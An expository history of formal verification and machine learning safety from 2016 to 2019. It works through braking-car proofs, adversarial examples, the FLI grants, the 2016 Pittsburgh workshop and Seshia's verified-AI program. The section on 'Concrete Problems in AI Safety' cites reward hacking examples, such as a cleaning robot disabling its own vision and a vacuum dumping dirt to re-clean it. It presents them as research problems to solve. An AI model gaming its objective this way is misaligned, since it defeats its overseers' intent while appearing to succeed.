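# Formal verification and machine learning safety, 2016 to 2019

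## What formal verification proves, and what machine learning changed

Formal methods is the branch of computer science that specifies, designs and checks computer systems by mathematical proof. Its best-known activity, formal verification, uses an algorithm or a written proof to show that a system meets a precise requirement in every situation that a mathematical description of its surroundings allows, whereas testing covers only the situations that somebody tried. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) traces the field to work by Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur in the late 1960s, with a forerunner by Alan Turing about twenty years earlier. Chip makers and the aircraft industry now use formal methods routinely.

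In machine learning, engineers collect examples instead of writing rules, then run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples. As such models moved into cars and other equipment that can hurt people, formal methods researchers asked whether their proofs could cover a component that nobody had written line by line. Machine learning researchers also worked on safety, mostly with other tools. What a proof requires helps explain why the two groups started from such different places.

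### Three inputs and an answer

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure. A verifier, which is a program that carries out the check, takes three inputs:

- a model of the system, S;
- an environment model, E, which is a mathematical description of everything the system interacts with;
- a specification, Φ, which is a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do.

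The verifier outputs YES if the system S satisfies the property Φ in the environment E, and NO otherwise. When the output is NO, the verifier usually also gives a counterexample, a concrete run of the system that violates Φ.

A car with automatic brakes is a small but complete example. In S, the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), takes 0.5 s to react once its distance sensor detects an object, and then brakes at a constant rate until it stops. E consists of a dry road, on which the brakes slow the car by 8 m/s every second, and a stationary object that the sensor detects 40 m ahead. Φ is the requirement that the distance between the car and the object never reaches zero.

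During the reaction time the car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m. Braking from speed v at rate a takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the braking distance is v²/(2a), which here is 400/16 = 25 m. The car stops after 35 m, with 5 m to spare, so the answer is YES.

Now let E contain a wet road, where the brakes manage only 5 m/s². The braking distance grows to 400/10 = 40 m and the total to 50 m, so the answer is NO. The counterexample is a run in which the car travels 10 m while reacting, brakes over the remaining 30 m and hits the object at 10 m/s. A designer can use this run to find a repair, such as keeping the car below about 17.6 m/s on this road so that it stops within the 40 m.

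The two answers do not conflict because each holds for its own E, so a proof for the dry road does not apply in the rain.

### How a verifier reaches its answer

Most formal verification relies on four kinds of tool. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also contain arithmetic. Engineers usually give the solver a description of a violation. With the object at 40 m, the car hits it if 10 + 200/a is at least 40, which simplifies to 30a ≤ 200. No number satisfies both this and a ≥ 8, so on the dry road no violation exists and the car is safe. If the second condition is a ≥ 5, the solver returns a counterexample such as a = 5.

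The introductory article *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* explains how an SMT solver divides its work, using the formula "a is not at least 3, and a is at least 3 or at least 5". The solver first replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable, and a SAT solver searches for values that satisfy the formula. It finds "not at least 3, but at least 5". A separate arithmetic procedure determines that this is impossible and adds a rule against it. The SAT solver then finds no candidates left, which proves that no such a exists. The same technique catches errors in code. A search routine may add two positions in a list, each equal to 2³⁰, and in 32-bit arithmetic the sum wraps around to a negative number. A solver with an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic finds those two values.

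Model checking explores every state that a finite model can reach and tests each against the specification. It runs automatically, but the number of possible states multiplies with every variable, so ten variables with a hundred values each make 10²⁰ combinations. Users therefore often check a simplified model, and Urban and Miné stress that the guarantee then holds only for that model.

Theorem proving relies more on people. In an interactive proof assistant, a person guides the construction of a proof and a small trusted program checks every step. This method can handle very rich specifications but takes a lot of skilled labor.

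Many tools cope with complexity by over-approximation, analyzing a simpler model that includes every real behavior and some impossible ones. If the roads in question never offer less than 7 m/s² of braking, the car stops within 38.6 m and is safe. A model that lets braking range from 5 to 8 m/s² will still produce a counterexample at 5, but this is a false alarm, since none of those roads is so slippery. The error is on the safe side, because a YES for the wider range would also hold for the real roads.

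A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Over-approximation keeps soundness but gives up completeness. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide correctness for every program, so a verifier for general software has to give something up. Urban and Miné list the options as full automation, generality or completeness. They leave out soundness because without it a positive result would prove nothing.

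### Where proof has worked

Intel's Core i7 processor is a well-documented success for formal verification in hardware. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) trace the company's focus on verifying arithmetic circuits to the Pentium division bug of 1994. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes how the team used proof as the main check on the processor's execution cluster, which carries out the computations for more than 2,700 distinct microinstructions. A single instruction on two 80-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, far more than any test campaign could cover. The team dropped coverage-driven testing, in which engineers list interesting scenarios and try to cover them all with random inputs, and spent about twenty person-years on verification.

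Three bugs still reached the first chips, the fewest for any cluster of the design. One came from an incomplete specification that treated an important condition as irrelevant. Another was in logic the team had not yet verified. In the third case, the cluster correctly followed a protocol that was itself wrong. This is Intel's own account, though a candid one, and none of the bugs came from a proof that certified something false.

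Outside researchers have tested a formally verified program, the CompCert compiler. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and CompCert's developers used a proof assistant to prove that its translation preserves the meaning of the source. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) ran randomly generated programs through several compilers and compared the results. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid inputs and silently produced wrong code on others. In CompCert they found six wrong-code bugs in a part that the proof did not cover, and two more problems that arose because its model of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. After repairs, six years of processor time turned up no wrong-code errors in the early 2011 version, and CompCert was the only compiler for which they could report this.

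In both projects, errors got in where Φ was incomplete, where the model did not match the machine, or where nobody had done a proof. The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, tell their users that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". They also publish a list of assumptions, including that the hardware works as the formal model predicts.

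### A camera in place of the distance sensor

Now suppose the car has a camera instead of a distance sensor, and a neural network must report whether there is a pedestrian ahead.

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, here the brightness of each pixel. The formula consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In many networks this function is the ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 and constant −1 turns the inputs 3 and 1 into 4. For the inputs 1 and 3, the sum is −2, so the ReLU gives 0. Without nonlinear functions, the layers would reduce to a single weighted sum, which is too simple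 to sort pictures well. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to make the outputs match the labels people gave to example pictures.

A trained ReLU network suits a verifier in one respect, because every weight is a known number. But the number of cases to check can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. Each ReLU either passes its input on or returns zero, so 300 of them allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The first algorithms for proving properties of networks had to limit this growth.

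Networks can also misclassify an image after a hardly perceptible change, which surprised the people who built them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found such images by searching for the small change that most increased a network's error. The same change could also fool a different network trained on different images, so the effect was not specific to one training run. Such an input, called an adversarial example, is an x̃ whose distance ‖x − x̃‖ from a real input x is very small but for which the model's output is wrong.

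*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the largely linear nature of neural networks. Arithmetic makes this plausible. If a weighted sum over 100,000 pixels has weights of average size 0.1, shifting each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the sum will increase it by 100, though nobody would notice the change in any one pixel. The question is still open, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists more than a decade of attacks, defenses and attempted explanations.

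Adversarial examples suggest one property that a verifier can check, namely that no change below a stated size alters the network's output for a particular picture. A proof of this is valuable, but it shows only that the output is stable. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original picture, it may miss the same pedestrian in every picture the proof covers.

Correctness is harder to write down. The braking Φ concerned one number, the distance to the object. For the network, Φ would have to state that, for every picture x, the output is "pedestrian" if and only if x shows a pedestrian. The output can be computed by arithmetic on pixels, but whether x shows a pedestrian is a human judgment. Nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the pixel patterns that show a person, whether walking, crouching, or partly hidden behind a van. Anyone who had one could run it on the camera's pictures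 instead of the network.

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found this problem in the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which assumes that engineers can specify each component completely. Following earlier work, they argue that recognizing a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable", because rules only partly capture human categories and people also need examples to learn them. They also argue that labeled training pictures cannot serve as the specification, because a training set is necessarily incomplete and a model that fits it is correct only with respect to it. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that, for images from an open environment, even a representative set may be impossible in theory.

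Engineers can write partial requirements. Salay and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, which filters out some false detections. For an emergency-braking system called SMIRK, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) requires the network to identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision in less than 4 seconds. At 20 m/s that is 80 m, enough to stop even on the wet road described above. The timing is exact, but "pedestrian" is still undefined. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) requires the box that the network draws to be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box around the whole pedestrian. Engineers can check this on any picture in which a person has marked the pedestrian, but they cannot prove it for all the unmarked pictures. One practitioner in the interview study *Requirements Engineering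 for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) said that his team did have requirements, but "very different from the traditional understanding of the specification".

Seshia and colleagues, who count specification among five challenges for verified AI, propose specifying the whole car rather than writing an exact Φ for the network. The braking requirement still applies after the change of sensor, since the car must still not hit anything. But the proof relied on the sensor detecting the object 40 m ahead. The margin was 5 m, or a quarter of a second at 20 m/s, and if the network misses the pedestrian for longer than that, the car violates Φ even on a dry road. Ruling this out would require E to describe every scene the camera might record, and the verifier to follow each one through the network.

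A learning-centered safety agenda is a research plan that seeks safety mainly through how models are trained, supervised and tested. Researchers who follow one start without a complete specification Φ. They try to get acceptable behavior by using examples, human feedback and trials, and they generally accept statistical evidence rather than requiring proof.

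## Verification in AI safety agendas up to the Pittsburgh workshop of June 2016

Formal verification already had a place in research plans for AI safety before 2016. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, published an open letter calling for research to keep AI robust and beneficial. It collected more than 8,000 signatures. Behind the letter was a list of research topics by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the physicist Max Tegmark, which *AI Magazine* printed later that year. In the version posted in 2016, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, sort the technical work under four headings:

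- verification, or how to prove that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?");
- validity, or how to ensure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviors ("Did I build the right system?");
- security, or how to prevent unauthorized people from manipulating the system;
- control, or how people can keep meaningful control of a system once it is running ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?").

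### What the 2015 priorities asked of proof

Russell and colleagues want safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars to be verifiable where possible. They cite two examples of recent progress, the operating-system kernel seL4, which has a machine-checked proof, and HACMS, a program at DARPA, the US military's research agency. HACMS set out to build cyber-physical systems (systems in which software controls physical equipment) with proofs of safety and security. It took a "clean-slate" approach, so its engineers designed software from the start to be provable.

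Russell and colleagues expect engineers to build AI on top of verified software of this kind, and they also want proofs about the design of the AI itself. Such proofs should be easiest if the design consists of separate modules, such as one that estimates the state of the world and one that chooses actions, because engineers can then combine guarantees about the parts. If one proof shows that a car's sensor detects every object within 40 m, and another shows that the car stops within 35 m after detecting an object, together they rule out a collision with a stationary object. Russell and colleagues concede that nobody yet had a formal "algebra" for defining and comparing such designs.

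They also describe robots as harder to verify than ordinary software, because a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part, whereas a software designer knows the machine the program will run on. One way around this is to prove that the robot acts correctly given the information it has, though this does not show that the information is correct.

Learning is the other obstacle. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees of the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε", but Russell and colleagues point out that these mostly cover simple settings and even there require prohibitively many examples. A textbook bound illustrates the scale. If a training procedure picks, from N possible models, one that makes no mistakes on m independent random examples, the guarantee holds when m is at least (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2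 to the power of 32 million possible settings, so ln N is about 22 million, and by this bound an error rate of at most 1% requires about 2.2 billion labeled examples. Even then, the guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the examples.

In discussing validity, Russell and colleagues explain how a verified system can still do harm. The proof's assumptions about the environment may be false, as on the wet road, or the requirements may be wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and which can empty its own container, will repeatedly dump and clean up the same dirt. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. No proof can catch such a mistake, because "it is not possible to verify the specification" when nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

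Russell and colleagues also describe a long-term problem with systems that modify themselves. Suppose a program may replace itself only with a version it has proved safe, and the new version will act on whatever it proves using the same rules of logic. To rely on those later proofs, the program would have to prove that its own rules never prove anything false. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents this, since a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The researchers did not know whether the problem could be overcome.

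Their agenda includes both proof and learning. Under long-term validity, they write that people may be unable to specify their preferences explicitly across broad domains, and they suggest inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what a person wants by observing their behavior.

### Grants and interviews

The Future of Life Institute then funded work of both kinds. Its first grants went to 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants. Its announcement, *$11M AI safety research program launched*, gives the total as about $7 million, from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, while its later *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. Three of the grants were clearly for formal verification.

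The largest of these, $200,000, went to André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University. His group had developed KeYmaera, a theorem prover for cyber-physical systems such as the braking car, and had used it to analyze the safety of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system. The analysis took "non-negligible effort", according to the project summary, and Platzer proposed to reduce that effort so that engineers could verify more AI-based systems. According to Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, the first year went mainly into the prover, including faster ways to construct proofs, with models of AI-based systems planned for the second.

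Alex Aiken of Stanford received $100,813 to verify programs that reason with probabilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken*, he planned to implement several standard algorithms that update beliefs from observations, and to prove that each implementation carries out the mathematics correctly. Such a proof would not show that the initial beliefs were sensible. If a model gives a pedestrian a 1% chance of stepping into the road when the true chance is 20%, a verified algorithm will correctly compute the consequences of that wrong number.

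Ramana Kumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, received $36,750 to work on the Gödel problem. Several researchers had proposed partial solutions on paper. He wanted to implement them in toy models because existing proof software had too little support for reasoning about itself.

The three grants total $337,563, or about 5% of the program. Stefano Ermon's project had a similar aim. He wanted methods for estimating probabilities that work on large problems and, like formal verification, supply "certificates" of their accuracy. But most of the money funded other kinds of work. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University planned learning systems that detect situations their designers never anticipated, then act cautiously or request help from a person. Paul Christiano proposed a system that acts as its human operator would, without involving the operator in each decision.

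The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, had approached verification researchers before these grants existed. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director in early 2014, published a series of interviews with them. In *Benjamin Pierce on clean-slate security architectures* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he interviewed Pierce, one of the researchers behind SAFE, a DARPA project to design secure hardware and software together. He also interviewed Kathleen Fisher, the manager of HACMS, who told him that researchers had been trying to prove programs correct for decades, with very little success until recently.

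In his interview, Gerwin Klein, a leader of the seL4 work, described seL4 as very small beside Linux, which has millions of lines of code. Its designers had also chosen a structure that kept the proof manageable. In Muehlhauser's summary, Klein thought truly autonomous systems were a long way off, but also that nobody could make a system safe if its behavior were truly unexpected. That is a serious objection to applying his methods to learned behavior, although it does not rule out proofs that the behavior stays within some limit.

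In April 2016 MIRI hosted a workshop on self-reference, type theory and formal verification. The Cambridge student Ramana Kumar attended, according to *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016). The same month a member of Platzer's group spoke at a Carnegie Mellon workshop on safe AI for cyber-physical systems.

### Two days in Pittsburgh

On June 27 and 28, 2016, Carnegie Mellon held a larger meeting in Pittsburgh, with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as co-host of the public second day. Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, announced 17 experts for that day. It was the third of four public workshops on AI that the White House office held that year with various partners, and officials expected to use the discussions in a public report. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and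 Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave the aim as productive collaboration between the people who develop AI, the people who apply it and the "assurance community", meaning specialists in showing that systems are safe. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry wrote their verified AI proposal for this workshop, though none of them was a speaker. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) gives the program:

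| Day | Session | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Context | Bill Scherlis (Carnegie Mellon), Ed Felten (White House science office), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) |
| June 27 | Perspective | Andrew Moore (Carnegie Mellon), Richard Mallah (Future of Life Institute), Tom Mitchell (Carnegie Mellon) |
| June 27 | Focus | Dario Amodei (Google Brain), Claire Le Goues (Carnegie Mellon), Robert Rahmer (IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder) |
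| June 28 | AI applications, safety requirements, big ideas | Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon), John Launchbury (DARPA), Jason Matheny (IARPA), Andy Grotto (National Security Council) |
| June 28 | AI algorithms, intrinsic safety, explanations, evaluations | Claire Tomlin (Berkeley), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State), Emma Brunskill (Carnegie Mellon), Michael Littman (Brown) |
| June 28 | Mathematical models and reasoning | Jeannette Wing (Microsoft), Kathleen Fisher (Tufts), Anupam Datta (Carnegie Mellon), Sarah Loos (Google) |
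| June 28 | Systems and safety engineering | Mike Wagner (Carnegie Mellon), Drew Bagnell (Uber), Reid Simmons (National Science Foundation), Brian Murray (the car parts maker ZF), Doug Schmidt (Vanderbilt) |

The main source for the mood at the workshop, and for much of what the speakers said, is one attendee's notes. He was concerned about the long-term control of AI and recorded mostly what related to it. He acknowledges that this selection makes superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) look like a more frequent topic than it was. He spoke with only about a dozen people from outside his own circle.

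By his account, most talks were about the verification and reliability of existing systems, with automated vehicles and health care as the usual examples. Moore, who said he was giving the consensus of Carnegie Mellon's computer scientists, expected verification to be difficult because the number of possible behaviors multiplies so fast. He discussed both randomized testing and theorem proving, and noted that people often find unsafe edge cases while attempting a proof. The next day, Loos said that proving an AI system safe can take an enormous amount of computation.

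Le Goues compared AI failures with software bugs in a talk, and wanted people to deal with the problems they already had before discussing killer robots from the movies. Matheny listed verification, validation, security and control as requirements for AI systems, almost exactly the four headings used by Russell and colleagues.

Dietterich distinguished errors that a system's model of the world allows for from events that the model leaves out. To deal with omitted events, he suggested larger models, several models running in parallel and creative searches for flaws. Such searches cannot show that no flaws remain. He also proposed defining important concepts in more than one way, such as identifying an object by both its owner and its purpose, so that a system would be less likely to overlook something that matters.

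Amodei thought the public paid too much attention to general or superhuman AI. He saw the long-term concerns as extreme versions of accident risk, considered it too early to work on them directly, and recommended starting with the safety of current systems. Most of his talk summarized a paper that he and five colleagues had released that month.

Long-term risk got a cool reception. The audience was amused when Horvitz called superintelligence the elephant in the room. He also said that scientists would have to engage with the experts who worried about it. Mallah, who had helped draft the 2015 priorities, spoke about machines whose goals differ slightly from human values, and nobody asked him anything in the panel that followed. Several speakers worried instead that an accident would frighten the public and stall the whole field. Moore thought this could happen within one or two years.

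The attendee based his belief that almost everyone dismissed long-term risk on reactions in the room and a few conversations, and he allowed that some people who took the risk seriously may not have spoken. If he was right, this skepticism may have helped to keep the two research communities apart. But the disagreement he recorded was over how far ahead to look. Amodei, a machine learning researcher, and Le Goues, who drew on software engineering, both wanted to start from present systems.

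### The five problems

The paper that Amodei summarized covers accidents, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, define as unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. Many of their examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn it a numerical reward. They illustrate five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

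- Avoiding negative side effects. The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Avoiding reward hacking, which means earning the reward in a way that defeats its purpose. If the reward is for seeing no mess, the robot may disable its own vision.
- Scalable oversight, or getting good behavior when proper feedback is too expensive to give often. The robot should throw away candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones, although it can only occasionally ask people what they have lost.
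- Safe exploration. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but must never try a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Robustness to distributional shift, which is a difference between the conditions of training and of use. Habits that suit an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective, or in formal terms a wrong specification Φ, as with the vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt. Amodei and colleagues looked for remedies in training. A designer could penalize a robot for breaking a vase but could not list everything else it might damage, so they considered a general penalty for changing the surroundings. The simplest version measures the distance d(sᵢ, s₀) between the present state sᵢ and an initial state s₀, but a robot with this penalty would also resist changes that other people make. Another version compares the result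 with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing can be harmful, for instance halfway through carrying a heavy box. Both penalties also depend on how the designer represents the state, which may determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or as always changing. Amodei and colleagues suggested that a robot might learn a suitable penalty from many tasks, since painting robots and cleaning robots should both avoid knocking over furniture.

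"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (June 2016) proposed testing its ideas by experiment. To test for side effects, an agent would move a block past vases, arranged differently each time, without being told to avoid them. If it learned to avoid them, it would then be tested in a real environment. Good results would be evidence for the method, but would not guarantee that the agent would avoid damage in any particular room.

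The best-known remark on formal verification in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" comes near the end, in a survey of other communities that work on safety. The paper praises researchers on cyber-physical systems for an "impressive and successful effort to formally verify the entire federal aircraft collision avoidance system". This is apparently the ACAS X work, which Platzer's project summary described more modestly as a safety analysis. The paper adds that to date this community "has not focused much on modern machine learning systems ...".

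Amodei and colleagues give no argument for the clause, but the number of cases in a large network and the lack of a complete Φ for perception were good reasons for it in June 2016. The word "often" matters because they recommend formal tools elsewhere in the paper. They list very careful engineering among the remedies for reward hacking, and write that formal verification or practical testing of parts of a system "is likely to be valuable". They do not expect it to find every bug, but they think engineers might create a small, highly reliable "core" agent that keeps the rest of the system behaving reasonably.

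In its discussion of distributional shift, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* borrows the idea of a contract from software design, where each component promises certain results as long as its inputs meet certain conditions. According to the paper, most learned models have only a brittle, unstated contract, which is that they work if the conditions of use match those of training. That condition is hard to check and rarely true. To get better contracts, the paper suggests reachability analysis, which optimizes performance on the condition that a known cautious controller can always bring the system back to a safe region. It also mentions model repair, in which engineers alter a trained model until it has a required safety property.

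Both lines of work also had funding from the Future of Life Institute. Christiano, one of the six authors, did part of his work on the paper under a grant from the same program that paid for Platzer's and Aiken's proofs.

### The White House report of October 2016

The White House office also asked the public for comments, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces some of them. A representative of X, Google's former research laboratory, agreed that the five problems were the right technical challenges. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence called for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering" that would learn from safety practice in other engineering fields, and it reported that most AI researchers doubted the prospect of superintelligence. Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, who was among those most worried about that prospect,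 included two of the five problems, scalable oversight and reward hacking, in his list of topics ready for funding.

The government's report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in October 2016. It discussed the open problems from *Concrete Problems* and sided with the majority in Pittsburgh on timing, agreeing with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that AI with the full range of human abilities was at least decades away. It concluded that concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near and medium term would be almost the same whether or not those fears were justified. The best preparation, according to the report, was to deal with existing risks to security, privacy and safety. The report also accepted the other side's view that the government should invest in research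 on the longer-term capabilities of AI and on how to manage them.

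## The 2016 proposal for verified artificial intelligence

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry posted their proposal on June 27, 2016, the day the Pittsburgh workshop opened. They define verified AI as the goal of designing AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances that they meet mathematically specified requirements. A verifier takes three inputs, the environment E, the specification Φ and the system S, and they treat each as a challenge because engineers struggle to supply it for a system that learns. The other two challenges are generating data for training and testing, and making verification work at the scale of modern AI.

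Each challenge comes with a principle, by which they mean a direction for research rather than a finished method. They count any technique that uses a formal specification as a formal method, even if the specification only guides a simulation, so their program includes much work that does not produce proofs. They revised the list in October 2017 but kept most of the ideas, which the latest text develops most fully.

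### Environment modeling and introspection

In the classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, the environment can affect the system only through a well-defined interface. A car in city traffic has no such interface. Its designers cannot list every variable that matters, and even when they know which road users are present, they know little about how those people will behave. This uncertainty is often why they use machine learning.

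Over-approximation, the usual way to handle missing knowledge, works badly here. If E lets any pedestrian jump in front of the car at any moment, the verifier will find a counterexample for every car that moves, and most of these will be useless. Adding probabilities to the model can exclude unrealistic cases, but engineers have to estimate those probabilities from data. Seshia and colleagues want the model to include the uncertainty of these estimates, so that a verifier would work with "between 1% and 3% of pedestrians step out" instead of exactly 2%. They also want models of human behavior that combine expert knowledge with data, for instance from driving simulators, and that the car updates on the road. Seshia (2017) illustrated this with a distracted driver and an attentive one in *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, a talk on cyber-physical systems.

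"Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" proposes introspection for environment variables that nobody can list. An algorithm analyzes the system and derives what must be true of the environment for the system to meet its specification Φ.

The braking car, with its object 40 m ahead, illustrates introspection. The earlier proof began with a known road, but introspection begins with the car and leaves the braking rate, b, unknown. The car covers 10 m before it brakes and 200/b m while braking, so it is safe if 10 + 200/b is less than 40. The environment assumption is therefore that b is more than 200/30, or about 6.67 m/s².

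Seshia and colleagues ideally want the weakest assumption that guarantees Φ. "b is at least 8" also guarantees Φ, but a car relying on this assumption would raise an alarm on a road with b = 7, where it needs only 38.6 m to stop. "b is at least 6" is too weak, because at b = 6 the car needs 43.3 m to stop.

They also want an assumption that the system can monitor while it runs. A car could estimate b from the way its wheels slip, and on the wet road, where b is 5, it could slow to 17.6 m/s and be safe again. The estimate has to come before an emergency stop begins, and it will contain errors. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) deals with monitors that have only a measurement, which may differ from the true value by up to a known amount. If the car's estimate can be wrong by 0.5 m/s², a reading of 6.9 is compatible with a true value of 7.1, which is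 safe, and with 6.5, which is not. Only a reading above 7.17 guarantees that the true value is safe.

*Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) worked through a harder case by hand. A self-driving car travels at 20 m/s in an empty lane beside five slower cars, any of which may pull out. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, reports their positions and speeds, and is assumed for simplicity to make no errors. The car needs 40 m to stop. Seshia concludes that it is safe for the moment if the nearest of the five moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next at less than 0.5 m/s. The other three are beyond the braking distance, so their movements need no limit. The car repeats the check every few milliseconds. Seshia allows two seconds for the stop, the time the car would take to cover 40 m without braking. Steady braking over that distance takes four seconds, so the true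 limits are probably stricter, though the assumption would have the same form.

He calls this reasoning tedious even for a small example with a perfect sensor, and wants algorithms to do it. He states the general problem as finding, for a given system, sensor model and Φ, an assumption Ψ such that the system satisfies "if Ψ, then Φ" in every environment consistent with the sensor model. Ψ must be easy to monitor, and it must fail well before Φ does, so that the system has time to react.

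Wenchao Li, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia already had an algorithm for a simplified version of the problem in 2014. It divides a road into ten regions. Car A must keep car B in view but can see only two regions ahead, and car C may cut in and block the view. The algorithm builds a graph of every way B and C can make A fail. It then looks for the lowest-weight set of moves that, if forbidden, would prevent every such failure, choosing only moves that come at least one step before the failure. For this road it found three moves. If B or C makes any of them, car A warns its driver to take over. Seshia acknowledges that the method is hard to scale up, needs a world that divides sensibly into regions, and uses a highly simplified sensor model.

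Other verification researchers have taken similar approaches. Ferrando, Dennis and Fisher (2018) verify a system against a model of its environment and then check during operation whether the real environment still matches the model. The method in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the weakest assumption under which the conventional part of a system meets the overall requirement. Proving that the neural network and its sensor satisfy this assumption is infeasible, so a monitor checks for violations at run time.

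The braking car's other assumption is that the sensor reports the object at 40 m. The car cannot monitor this assumption from the sensor's own readings, because an object that the sensor misses produces no reading.

### Specifying the whole system

Since nobody can write an exact Φ for a pedestrian detector, Seshia and colleagues suggest starting with a Φ for the larger system that contains it. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the requirement for a car with automatic emergency braking in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time:

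G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at all times", AV is the autonomous vehicle, and dist is the distance between the vehicle and an object around it. The formula requires the vehicle to stay more than Δ away from every object while it is moving. It has no terms for pixels or pedestrians, and it applies equally to vehicles with lidar and vehicles with cameras.

An engineer can work back from this requirement to the network. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) examined whether a learned component's errors can make the whole system fail. In his talk the same year, Seshia explained that the engineer analyzes the car twice, first assuming the network is always right and then assuming it is always wrong. The network's output matters only in situations where the two analyses disagree.

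On the dry road, the braking car needs 35 m to stop. If an object comes into view 30 m ahead in the lane, the car hits it even with a perfect network, so the speed or the brakes are at fault. If the object stands beside the lane, the car passes it safely even if the network misses it. The network matters for objects in the lane that come into view more than 35 m ahead, and it must report them before the distance falls to 35 m. If an object appears at 40 m and the camera takes 30 pictures a second, the network can miss the object in the first seven pictures and the car will still stop in time.

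A list of misclassified pictures is therefore a poor measure of danger. Seshia showed two errors by Inception-v3, a widely used image network. One "may not be of concern", while the other was a hazard for the braking system. The whole-car requirement has the advantage of separating these two kinds of error, which a requirement on single pictures cannot do.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues acknowledge one limit to this gain. Engineers can use the constraints derived for the network to decide where to search for counterexamples, but the constraints do not amount to a specification of the network. Large systems need compositional verification, which combines proofs about their parts, and the network is a part without a specification. Seshia and colleagues list compositional reasoning without complete specifications as a research problem.

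The requirement also has to cover objects the car does not know about, so nobody can guarantee the formula at run time, as Seshia concedes in his 2019 paper. He suggests a weaker requirement that covers only the objects the sensors detect, and only for a short period. This is sound only if it implies the original requirement. It does in his traffic example, because he assumes that the lidar covers the whole scene.

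If a car's neural network misses a pedestrian in the camera image, the car can hit that person and still satisfy the weaker requirement, because it kept its distance from every object it detected. To guarantee the original requirement, an engineer needs a sensor model that assumes the network misses nobody in the car's path. But that assumption is a specification of the network, and specifying the whole car was supposed to make one unnecessary.

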